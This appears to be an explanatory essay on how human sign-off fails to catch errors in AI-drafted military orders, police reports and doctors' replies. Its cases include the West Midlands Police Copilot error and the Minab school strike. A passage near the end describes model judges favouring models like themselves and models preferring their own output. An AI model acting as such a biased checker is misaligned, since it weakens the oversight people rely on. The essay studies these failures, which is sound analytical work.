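The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. Army headquarters are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to the units below them. If 23 hours was a third, those units had about 46 hours to make their own plans and rehearse. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and within an hour sent its battalions a warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing.

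The captains argue that the main benefit was time for the commander and staff to think. They also think the transcript preserved the commander's ideas better than the usual process, in which someone takes notes, interprets them and rewrites them in the Army's format. This is reasonable, because removing a human rewrite removes one chance to change the meaning. But they did not measure this, and they were judging their own brigade's work.

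Some drafts named the wrong units or reversed phase lines, which are map lines that units use to coordinate their movement. The AI also gave other map features plausible names that did not appear in the original order, and it miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a meeting with another unit. They call the problem "hidden confidence" because the AI wrote its mistakes as smoothly as everything else.

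According to the captains, the heads of the staff sections caught these errors because they refused to trust an unchecked draft. The article gives no count of the errors and could list only those the staff noticed, so we can't calculate a detection rate. The errors were also easier to catch because the officers had been in the room when the plan took shape and could compare the draft with what they remembered. A company commander who receives the finished order can't make that comparison. He might notice that his own company's name was wrong, but he would probably accept a reversed phase line in another unit's sector.

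The brigade kept AI out of the choice of plan. Its officers developed the options by hand at the map, and the captains want units to prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent without explicit human validation. An exercise at the Army War College suggests why the order of work matters. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) recounts that in July 2025, a team playing a Pacific wargame asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but didn't account for resource limits. The players based their thinking on it and realized only after thirty minutes that it would not work. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The remark is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

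A tired officer sketching the plan on a whiteboard might have made the same mistake, but the plan would have looked rough, and an empty box beside "fuel" or "ammunition" would have prompted someone to ask. The AI's plan left out the resources with no visible gap to show the team they were missing.

A model can also help a staff find gaps. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer went to a planning meeting with awkward questions that AI had generated, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. The captains thought this was the most underappreciated use.

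A language model won't find every gap. In another War College exercise, students wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack and never mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan didn't raise it either. That one omission, which the students also made, is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI can't make the kind of inference an unfamiliar situation requires. Donovan also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from the two exercises anecdotal.

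### Detail that nobody decided

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. It is most useful when the plan fails, because subordinates who know the purpose can choose another way to achieve it without calling for new instructions.

Suppose the commander of the fictional brigade says, "Close the east road and clear the culvert so the fuel convoy can get through at nine." A model turns this into a two-page order. Here are four of its lines.

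| Line in the draft | What the commander had decided |
|---|---|
| "Roadblocks in place by 07:30." | To close the road, but not when |
| "Engineers search the culvert for explosives." | To "clear" the culvert, in a sense he did not specify |
| "Second Platoon secures the north side." | Nothing about platoons |
| "Keep civilians at least 300 meters away." | Nothing about civilians |

Each line is sensible, and a human staff would have added similar ones. But an officer who picks 07:30 has worked back from the convoy's schedule and can explain the consequences of a delay. If a model picked the time and an officer approved it because it seemed reasonable, nobody has worked that out. The second line also fixes one meaning of "clear" without anyone asking the commander what he meant.

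The platoon leader can't tell which lines of the order matter to the commander. If a crowd gathers 200 meters from the culvert, he may spend half an hour pushing it back to a distance nobody chose, and delay the convoy that the operation was for.

The next headquarters may then ask its own model for a short version. Suppose the order contains 20 instructions, of which the commander decided 5 and the drafting model added 15, and that the summary has room for 8. If the second model had no way to tell them apart and chose at random, the summary would on average contain 2 of the commander's points and 6 of the additions:

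8 × 5/20 = 2

A real model would do better than this, because Army orders have a labeled place for the mission and the intent. But in the relays that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran, attributed claims were among the first details to disappear, and "the commander wants the convoy through by nine" is an attributed claim. If the company then asks a model to expand the summary into its own order, the model will add new details around the old ones. The platoon could receive a complete, well-organized order that includes "300 meters" but doesn't mention the convoy.

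Officers often misunderstood their commanders long before language models drafted orders. In an experiment that Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and researcher, described in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), battalion commanders gave their company commanders orders that included a statement of intent. Shattuck then presented the company commanders with developments that the orders did not cover and asked what they would do. Their decisions matched what their battalion commander wanted only 34% of the time. The other decisions were not necessarily bad, since two competent officers can solve a problem differently, but in those cases the statement of intent had failed to guide the company commanders as it was meant to.

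With a baseline that low, model drafting could plausibly help. Subordinates may understand the purpose better if the order contains more of what the commander said, as the captains at Fort Polk believe theirs did, but less well if the order surrounds one sentence of purpose with two pages of instructions.

An army could test the effect of model-drafted orders by repeating Shattuck's experiment. Half of the company commanders would receive the intent in the commander's own words with a short order, and the other half would receive a model's full draft. Both groups would face the same unexpected situation. If the second group's decisions matched the commander's less often, proofreading the drafts would not have predicted the difference, because every line could have been correct.

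## Why people approve drafts that contain errors

Armies, police forces and hospitals rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes before a message goes further. That person's approval is the *sign-off*. A doctor signs off on a reply to a patient by pressing "send", while a police report may need approval from several superiors, none of whom saw the events or the notes. Sign-off protects only against the errors people find when they read a finished draft.

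### What a reviewer does before signing

Suppose a model in the fictional battalion summarizes the corporal's report, and an officer has to approve the summary. The officer checks that the sentences fit together and that the summary covers what brigade asked for. The officer also compares it with what they already know or believe about the east road. If something still looks wrong, the officer may open the patrol's original message. The table shows which errors each step could reveal.

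| Error in the draft | Reading for sense | Comparing with own knowledge | Opening the patrol's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five men in one line, six in the next | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| The wrong patrol's name | No | If the officer knows who was out | Yes |
| "Armed" instead of "possibly armed" | No | If the officer already has doubts | Yes |
| No mention of the 800-meter distance | No | No | Yes |
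| A rifle that was really a shovel | No | No | No |

Checking whether a draft makes sense works best when the draft is badly written, and models seldom write badly. Comparing the draft with what the reader already knows catches more errors, but it makes the reader suspicious of anything surprising, whether or not it is true. An officer who expects bombs on the east road will approve "possibly laying a bomb" and question "possibly unblocking a drain". The drone crew in Uruzgan did much the same when they questioned the screeners' report of children.

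Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the text contains no sign of them. An officer who always asks how far away the patrol was would notice that the distance was missing, but the draft wouldn't prompt anyone else to ask.

Opening the original would reveal every error in the table except the corporal's own, but it takes time. If the officer approves 40 summaries a night and needs six minutes to find and read each original, the checks take four hours. If one summary in 40 contains a serious error, the officer spends those four hours to find one mistake. A commander waiting for the reports will notice the delay every night but may never notice a mistake that gets through.

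### Doctors and the replies they sent

The closest experiment to a real sign-off comes from primary care, where software drafts doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

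In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors failed to fix an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each faulty draft, epocrates reports, and only one doctor fixed all four. The errors included wrong facts and harmful omissions, and some had serious implications for safety, according to Medical Economics.

The doctors still liked the drafts. Ninety percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, but only 70% agreed that they were accurate. So at least four of the 20 doctors trusted drafts that they did not agree were accurate. Perhaps they expected to catch any errors themselves when they read the drafts.

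A detection rate of one in three gives a rough idea of how good a model's drafts need to be. Suppose doctors who write their own replies make errors in 4% of them. If two-thirds of a model's errors survive review, its drafts can contain errors in up to 6% of cases before patients are worse off:

0.06 × 0.67 = 0.04

So with review, the model can make about one and a half times as many errors as the doctor would without causing more harm, assuming that the errors are equally harmful and the doctor's edits don't add new ones. Review gives some protection, but much less than people tend to imagine when they hear that a doctor approves every message.

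The experiment was small, and the patients were fictitious. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years might notice a mistake that these doctors could only have caught by checking the record. Every participant reviewed AI drafts, so the results don't show how many errors they would have missed in a colleague's drafts. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty. If errors were rarer, doctors would have more reason to relax, as the document readers in an earlier experiment did when they followed a reliable first reader.

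Doctors in real clinics may be more selective than the simulation suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. But these edits did not necessarily correct errors. The drafts were generally longer than the doctors' own replies, so a doctor might cut polite sentences and still leave in a wrong dose.

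The review also found no consistent time savings. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system and concluded that mistakes in drafts can cost doctors time (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). A doctor who checked every draft against the patient's record might save no time.

### Automation bias and the answer already on the page

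Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, takes two forms. People may act on a wrong output even though evidence against it is available, as when an officer approves "armed" without opening the patrol's message. They may also overlook a problem because the output omits it, as when an officer never asks about the distance.

Some of this trust is sensible, because rechecking everything a good tool produces would leave little benefit from using it. But a reviewer is there to catch the tool's occasional errors, and the students who inspected circuit boards after a reliable robot were worse at catching errors than students who worked alone.

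Unlike the robot, a language model can supply an answer where the reviewer would have had none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit that they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In a patrol report, "not known" is often the correct entry. An officer might well write that on an empty line about civilians, but if the model has already filled in "No civilians nearby", the officer has to delete a definite statement and admit to not knowing.

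Some psychologists now use the term "cognitive surrender" for the wider habit of letting an AI's reasoning replace one's own. In one survey, knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI. These reports are a rough guide at best, because people may misjudge their own effort.

An incentive to be accurate did not stop people from accepting wrong AI advice, but in the 2018 experiment on monitoring an automated system, people who expected feedback on their performance largely stopped loafing. This may be because someone monitoring a machine can catch more failures by checking it more often, while someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can't find it by trying harder. If that is right, holding reviewers to account will help most where they can easily open the source. These experiments did not test this explanation directly.

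Expertise also helps less than one might hope. The qualified doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The staff officers at Fort Polk caught errors in their AI-drafted orders partly because they had helped make the plan. Doctors can recognize a dangerous dose from their training, but to notice that a draft is wrong because the patient stopped taking a drug last month, they need to know the patient or open the record.

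The epocrates summary recommends comprehensive training and software that detects errors. Both ideas are reasonable, but Biro and colleagues tested neither. Teaching people that models invent facts could make them more suspicious without showing them which sentence to suspect.

### The football match that never took place

A police case in England shows how sign-off can work under pressure. On November 6, 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away fans in the stadium. The local safety advisory group, which the city council convenes to advise on safety at events, had banned them. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, whose report described a match that never happened.

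Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, investigated at the home secretary's request. He reviewed about 200 documents and conducted 20 interviews before setting out his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Parliament's Home Affairs Committee held its own inquiry and published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* in February 2026. Together, the two accounts show the order of events.

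| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2025 | A police commander briefs the advisory group orally. |
| October 10 | A more senior commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Maccabi fans. |
| October 16 | Police give another oral briefing, without those claims. The group advises that away fans should get no tickets. |
| October 24 | Police present a written report that repeats the inaccurate claims and adds others, including the false match. |
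| December 1 | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. |
| January 6, 2026 | Guildford tells the committee that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. |
| January 12 | Guildford writes to the committee that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. |

The false match can't have influenced the original advice, because it first appeared eight days later. But the October 24 meeting was supposed to consider the matter afresh, and the ban stayed in place. Later accounts sometimes fail to distinguish the original advice from the October 24 review. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, said the October 24 document "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans.

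The force had grounds for concern. It had reliable intelligence of high tension in Birmingham, and there had been serious disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax in November 2024. The force at first planned to let away fans attend, but changed its mind after reading Dutch reports and holding a video call with Dutch commanders on October 1, 2025.

Nobody recorded that call. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw away the notes, which might have settled later disputes. Everyone else in the force therefore relied on one officer's summary of what the Dutch commanders had said, and Cooke could not establish exactly what they had told the officer.

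### One invented match and seven exaggerations

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the report | Cooke's finding |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on November 9, 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| More than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli military | The claim merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
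| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
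| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

An employee of the force told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". It was the easiest of the eight errors to check, since anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures. It was also probably the least important, because a past match is weak evidence of how dangerous the fans were.

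The other seven claims all made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, seem worse. Several are distortions that people could easily produce when relaying a message. One assault became assaults, and a fan ending up in the canal became fans throwing others in. To find these errors, someone would have had to check the Dutch reports, which the force had, or phone the Dutch police. *The Sunday Times* phoned them and reported in November that they did not recognize parts of the document.

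The number of officers is the most revealing, because it changed several times. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had sent 1,200 officers to the Amsterdam match and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The force's records of the briefing gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam. The October 10 letter gave the same figure, but the October 24 report gave 5,000. Guildford later called this a "professional assumption", according to the Home Affairs Committee. The advisory group's chair had received two different figures from the same force within two weeks. A reader comparing the two documents could have seen that at least one was wrong.

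Cooke attributed only the false match to AI, but the committee saw confidential material indicating that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also concluded that an AI search had supplied some of the information in the October 10 letter, dated six days before the group advised the ban. The committee did not say which claims came from Copilot, so nobody outside the inquiries can say how many of the seven exaggerations began with a person.

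Police did not repeat the inaccurate claims at the October 16 meeting, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban. This makes it harder to say that AI had no effect on the ban.

### Why nobody stopped it

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment and how strongly it made its case. Jacques (2026) reports in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that Cooke's inspectorate defines confirmation bias as a tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or an intention to distort the facts caused the errors.

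His finding fits the seven exaggerations well, since random mistakes would have made the fans look better about as often as worse. The force had also sought little information that might have changed its mind. It spoke to police in the Netherlands but not to police in countries where Maccabi had played more recently, and it consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban.

Confirmation bias is a weaker explanation for the false match, because the match did little to support the force's view. Automation bias or inattention seems more likely. The sentence named an opponent, a competition and an exact date, so it looked as if somebody had copied it from a fixture list.

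Besides containing false statements, the police evidence to the advisory group was unbalanced. In September, the force had received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The committee found that the force's evidence nevertheless focused heavily on the danger from Maccabi fans. A member of the group who followed football might have spotted the West Ham error, but could have checked every statement about Amsterdam without learning how serious the threat to the visitors was.

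Cooke found that some of the information in the report had never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, which should have examined it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate what it presented. The force approved the report at its most senior level, which gave it authority with the advisory group. But a senior officer reading a finished document is poorly placed to do the work of specialists who know where each claim came from.

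The timing made it even less likely that anyone would read the report skeptically. The chair requested it after the group had advised the ban and the decision had drawn heavy public criticism. The people who wrote it were explaining a position that their force had taken in public, and anyone who found a serious error would have created a problem for their superiors. The committee also faulted the advisory group for not challenging the police, since much of what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record.

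In his evidence to Parliament, Guildford also passed on a wrong conclusion that others had given him. On January 6 he told the committee that he had "a note" about the use of AI and that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he testified, although others in the force knew by then. It still criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since members had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. He stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

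The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized. An employee who breaks a rule to use a tool has a reason to hide it, and the people who signed the report did not know to look for the kind of error the tool makes. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). A ban may reduce AI errors, but it could also make the remaining ones harder to trace.

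### Who answers for text they did not write

In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people over the case, three of them for possible gross misconduct. One of the three, a staff member, allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. Another, a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The third, Guildford, may have failed to make sure that such an influential document received proper scrutiny. The IOPC is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct, and says that the investigations will not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

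There is a strong case for holding the signer responsible. By signing, a person vouches for the text to the next reader, and a signature would lose that meaning if the signer could blame the software. The signer can also refuse, which the model cannot. If the person who ran the search, the person who compiled the report and the person who approved it could each blame someone else, nobody in the chain would have much reason to open the source.

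Holding reviewers accountable for errors does not give them more time or information to find them. A battalion officer with 40 summaries to approve can't spend four hours checking them, even if a regulation holds signers accountable. If headquarters knows this and still treats the signature as proof of a check, the officer is mainly there to be punished when something goes wrong. In that case, the organization that set the workload should share the responsibility.

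It is fairer to judge each person by what they could have found out with reasonable effort. In Birmingham, the staff member knew that Copilot had supplied the match and could have noted this in the draft or checked that the match took place. The officer compiling the report could have asked where each claim came from. The chief constable could not be expected to know West Ham's fixtures from 2023, but he could have asked whether the intelligence unit had examined the report. The IOPC's allegations are broadly consistent with this test. The test would also hold the analyst in the Chinese ship case heavily responsible, because the analyst knew that a chatbot had helped to identify the cargo and later readers did not.

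The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor. According to Police Professional, the inspectorate recommended that chief constables set up robust quality checks for intelligence products and risk assessments prepared with AI. It also called for new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare any use of AI tools and always have a person verify AI-generated material.

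Declaring AI use would help, because a later reader usually can't tell from the text. The verification rule is less useful unless it specifies what the person has to do. An officer could claim to have followed it whether they looked up West Ham's fixtures for November 2023 or just read the sentence twice and found it plausible.

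## How one error becomes several reports and a fast decision

The police report in Birmingham went to one advisory group. A military report usually goes to several headquarters at once, and each may rewrite it for others. An error that gets past sign-off can therefore spread, come back looking like confirmation, and lead someone to act before anyone finds it.

### Copies and corrections

Suppose the fictional battalion sends a faulty summary to 12 recipients, and each has a 10% chance of noticing the error. If they read it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

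1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72

Wide distribution therefore makes the error more likely to be found, since a single reader would have found it only one time in ten. But the discovery helps the other 11 recipients only if they hear about it. Suppose each recipient has already used the summary in a document for four more people. The battalion sends all 12 recipients a correction, and nine of them forward it. Of the 48 people who got those documents, 36 learn about the error and 12 don't. People have an obvious reason to forward a report of a bomb team quickly, but they can easily put off forwarding a message that cancels it.

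Language models can make the copies harder to find. Someone who forwards a report by hand usually sends everyone the same words, so a search for a phrase finds every copy. A model can write separate versions for the engineers, the artillery and the supply staff in seconds. "Bomb team" might become "explosive threat" in one and "sabotage cell" in another, and a search for the original phrase would find neither. If an officer uploaded the faulty summary to a question-answering tool, the model may also still draw on it after the battalion has withdrawn it.

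### One farmer, two reports

*False corroboration* occurs when two or more reports seem to confirm each other but rest on the same source or error. In this invented example, a patrol sends one report to both its battalion and a nearby engineer company.

| Time | Writer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Patrol | "Farmer says nephew saw men unloading long tubes at the brickworks last night. Could be drainpipe. Farmer didn't see it himself." |
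| 09:40 | Battalion, using a model | "Local source reports possible mortar tubes at brickworks." |
| 10:05 | Engineer company, using a model | "Unidentified men delivered suspected mortars to the old kiln overnight." |
| 10:30 | Brigade intelligence officer | "Two units report suspected mortars at the brickworks." |

The last line is accurate, because two units did report suspected mortars. The reports came from different units at different times, in different words, and one mentioned a kiln, so the brigade officer had reason to treat them as separate. If both units had forwarded the patrol's message unchanged, the officer would have read about the same farmer, nephew and drainpipe twice. People also remove such clues when they rewrite reports, but with a model, rewording takes no more effort than forwarding.

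Suppose there was a 10% chance of mortars at the brickworks before any report arrived, and a report like the farmer's is three times as likely if the mortars are there as if they aren't. One report triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A second, independent report would triple them again to 9:9, or 50%. So a brigade commander who mistakes one report for two independent ones may put the chance at 50% when the evidence supports only 25%.

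The claim can then return to where it started and appear to be confirmed, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. If the battalion receives the brigade's message and asks its model to update the daily summary, the new summary may list the mortars as confirmed by brigade, even though brigade was relying on the battalion's own report.

### The uranium papers

A well-documented case predates language models by two decades. In October 2001, Italian intelligence began sending reports to the CIA of a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. A year later, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record the deal. In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, so a second country seemed to have confirmed the story.

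In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the papers were forgeries. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the United States learned that same week that the French had based their initial assessment on the same papers. But the British government maintained that it had other intelligence about Niger, and an official British review accepted this in 2004.

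Intelligence services hide their sources even from allies, so the Americans could not easily see what the French view was based on. In the fictional brigade, both units would gladly have said that their information came from the farmer, but their models had left him out.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two reports can also contain the same error when their sources are separate. If another patrol, ten kilometers away, reports men carrying "long tubes", and the same model changes that to "mortars" too, brigade will see a pattern that the model created. An army could give each unit a different model, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

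Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match about 33% of the time.

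An army that buys models from different companies may still get the same errors from them. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. An army that upgrades all its models may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could appear in several units' reports at once.

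An earlier test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these problems, since the models are sometimes right when all 37 agree on a different answer.

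The newest figures, from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), are higher: models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which one. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors. Weaker models in the pool could also have lowered it, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared errors.

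All of this evidence comes from exams, and people who write exams try to make the wrong options tempting. Presumably, human candidates often choose the same wrong answers too. A summary has no list of options, and a model can get it wrong in countless ways, so two models might invent different details to fill the same gap. But there are fewer ways to leave out a hedge. Two summaries that both omit "could be drainpipe" make the same error, and that omission turned the farmer's story into a threat.

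### Using a second model as a checker

A staff could have a second model grade the first one's summaries, but the grader may approve errors it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had several models judge the answers of dozens of others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, which fits what Kim and colleagues saw.

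Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported a related bias in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Models preferred their own output to better human work. An officer who asks a model to choose between its own draft and one a colleague wrote may get the worse draft and a fluent explanation for choosing it.

It is probably better to have the second model summarize the same reports without seeing the first version, and have someone look into any differences. Suppose each model makes an error in 100 out of 1,000 summaries. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10 of the same summaries, and if a third of those contained the same mistake, about 3 errors would go unnoticed. Now suppose the models share weaknesses, so that both are wrong on 50 of the same summaries and make the same mistake in 60% of them:

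50 × 0.6 = 30

Thirty errors now get through instead of three, but comparing the summaries still catches 70 of the first model's 100 errors. It also flags 50 summaries in which only the second model was wrong. Opening the originals of these 120 summaries takes 12 hours at six minutes each, while opening all 1,000 would take 100 hours. About 3.4% of the 880 summaries on which the models agree contain an error, compared with 10% of the first model's 1,000 summaries.

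These inputs are invented, and real summaries would also differ in harmless ways that take time to sort out. Still, the example suggests that a second model is useful for deciding which reports a person should open. It becomes dangerous if staff treat agreement between the models as corroboration, because the remaining errors are the ones both models make.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. US military investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The main accounts come from journalists citing unnamed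 sources and from a United Nations fact-finding mission.

The intended target was apparently an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, relays CNN's investigation for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes Bloomberg's. Together they give this history.

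| Date | What was known or available |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building and the base on one site. |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance. |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. |
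| December 2025 | Images show people playing in the schoolyard. |
| Before the strikes | Two target databases carry warnings that information on Iranian targets needs updating. Commanders approve the targets anyway. |

The analyst's note correcting the error never reached the people approving targets, but the databases' warnings did. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, in a rush to provide targets, bypassed them for "expediency".

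In Uruzgan, the screeners made a clear statement about children, but the commander received it as a doubt. In the Minab case, according to CNN, people received a warning and overrode it, possibly because so many records had the same one. Many lower-priority targets still had old information when the war began, some of it ten years old. If hundreds of entries have the same warning, people can't tell from it which one is now a school.

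According to Yuan, Pentagon leaders had been pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the most threatening ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order was defensible because launchers, unlike bases, move. But it left until last the fixed sites, which had had the longest time to change since their last review, and analysts never updated some of them.

Bloomberg's sources also cited staff cuts. The Pentagon had reduced its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the region, went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but planners had prepared target lists in advance, so much of the checking could have taken place earlier. The image with the separate entrance was almost ten years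 old.

### What part AI played at Minab

Central Command used Maven to assemble and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Bloomberg reported that some personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. So some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. Palantir later added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

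Erfan's summary lists overreliance on AI alongside old data and staff cuts, though his headline blames AI. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people rather than the software. The article notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images.

The role of language models is even less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. Nothing published so far shows that a model reworded the entry for Minab or dropped a warning from it. The false statement was a database record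 that had once been at least partly true. The strike is therefore better evidence about speed and misplaced trust in software than about errors in summaries.

The UN mission called the strike a war crime. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States carried out the attack and found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynetnews, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that American forces acted "while being aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian site. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make its case.

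Ynetnews, citing the UN document, also reports that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The accounts of CNN's and Bloomberg's investigations do not mention this. If true, it would change the story somewhat, because relying on a recent tip about a person is a different kind of error from relying on an old label on a building.

Lessons from the strike also spread slowly within the military. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN article, describes three stages of review that normally follow a notable strike. Analysts finished the first two within a week. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third, which examines all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see the findings from the separate inquiry's interviews, although commanders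 still launching strikes could have used them to avoid mistakes. A US official responded that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

### Whether faster summaries leave more time for checking

Faster drafting need not mean less care, because staff can use the time they save to read the original messages. In the Chinese ship case, officials still had time to examine the report after aircraft had taken off, because a ship takes a while to intercept. An army that can produce a report an hour sooner could likewise choose to spend that hour checking it.

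An officer might have an eight-hour shift to summarize 40 reports, with each summary taking ten minutes to write by hand and six to check against the original. Writing them all would take 400 minutes, leaving 80 minutes to check 13 summaries, about a third. If a model cut the writing time to two minutes per summary, the officer could check all 40 and have 160 minutes left.

This works only while the number of reports stays near 40. At 120 reports, the officer can again check only about a third. At 200, the officer has time to check 13, or 6.5%. In this example, the model lets the officer check a larger share of reports as long as their number doesn't triple.

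The captains at Fort Polk and the Home Office pilot both reported faster work without an obvious loss of quality, which is some evidence for the hopeful version, though the Home Office had specialists screen the summaries first. Neither measured how much of the saved time went into checking, and the clinics that tested AI-drafted replies did not consistently save time.

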